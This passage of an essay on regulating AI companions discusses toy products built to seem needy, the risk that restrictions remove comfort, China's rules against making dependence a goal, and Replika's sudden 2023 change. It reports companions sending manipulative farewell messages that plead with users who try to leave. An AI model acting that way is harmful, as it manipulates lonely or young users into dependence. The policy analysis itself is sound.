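A toy company can build on such a model and still produce a needy pet. It might instruct the model to play a creature that hates being alone, or add a recorded whimper that doesn't come from the model. Tests of ChatGPT or Claude in their ordinary form would not detect either. The toymaker has to test the finished product, including its body, voice and notifications, over the weeks in which a bond forms.

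### Would restrictions take comfort away?

One objection to all these rules is that they could deprive lonely people of something that helps them. After China's measures took effect, a therapist told TechRadar, *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* (2026). De Freitas's experiments on loneliness support the point, at least in the short term.

The objection is a strong reason not to ban companions, but it gives little reason to let them plead with users who try to leave. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed after a manipulative farewell message, so removing the message would take away little pleasure, and people could still come back the next evening. China's measures make a similar distinction. They encourage companies to develop companionship for older people but forbid them to make dependence a goal.

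Banning virtual relatives for minors could protect a child from a deep, one-sided bond, but it could also take away something that comforts a bereaved teenager. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Sixth Tone, worries that emotional investment in these services can cause psychological dependence and weaken people's social skills. No long-term evidence shows how often either outcome occurs. Regulators who choose a ban can at least make exceptions for supervised therapy and review the ban as evidence arrives.

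A regulator that forced a change as sudden as Replika's in 2023 could cause the distress it wanted to prevent. A gradual change with an explanation would be kinder to people already attached to a machine and would give them time to find company elsewhere.
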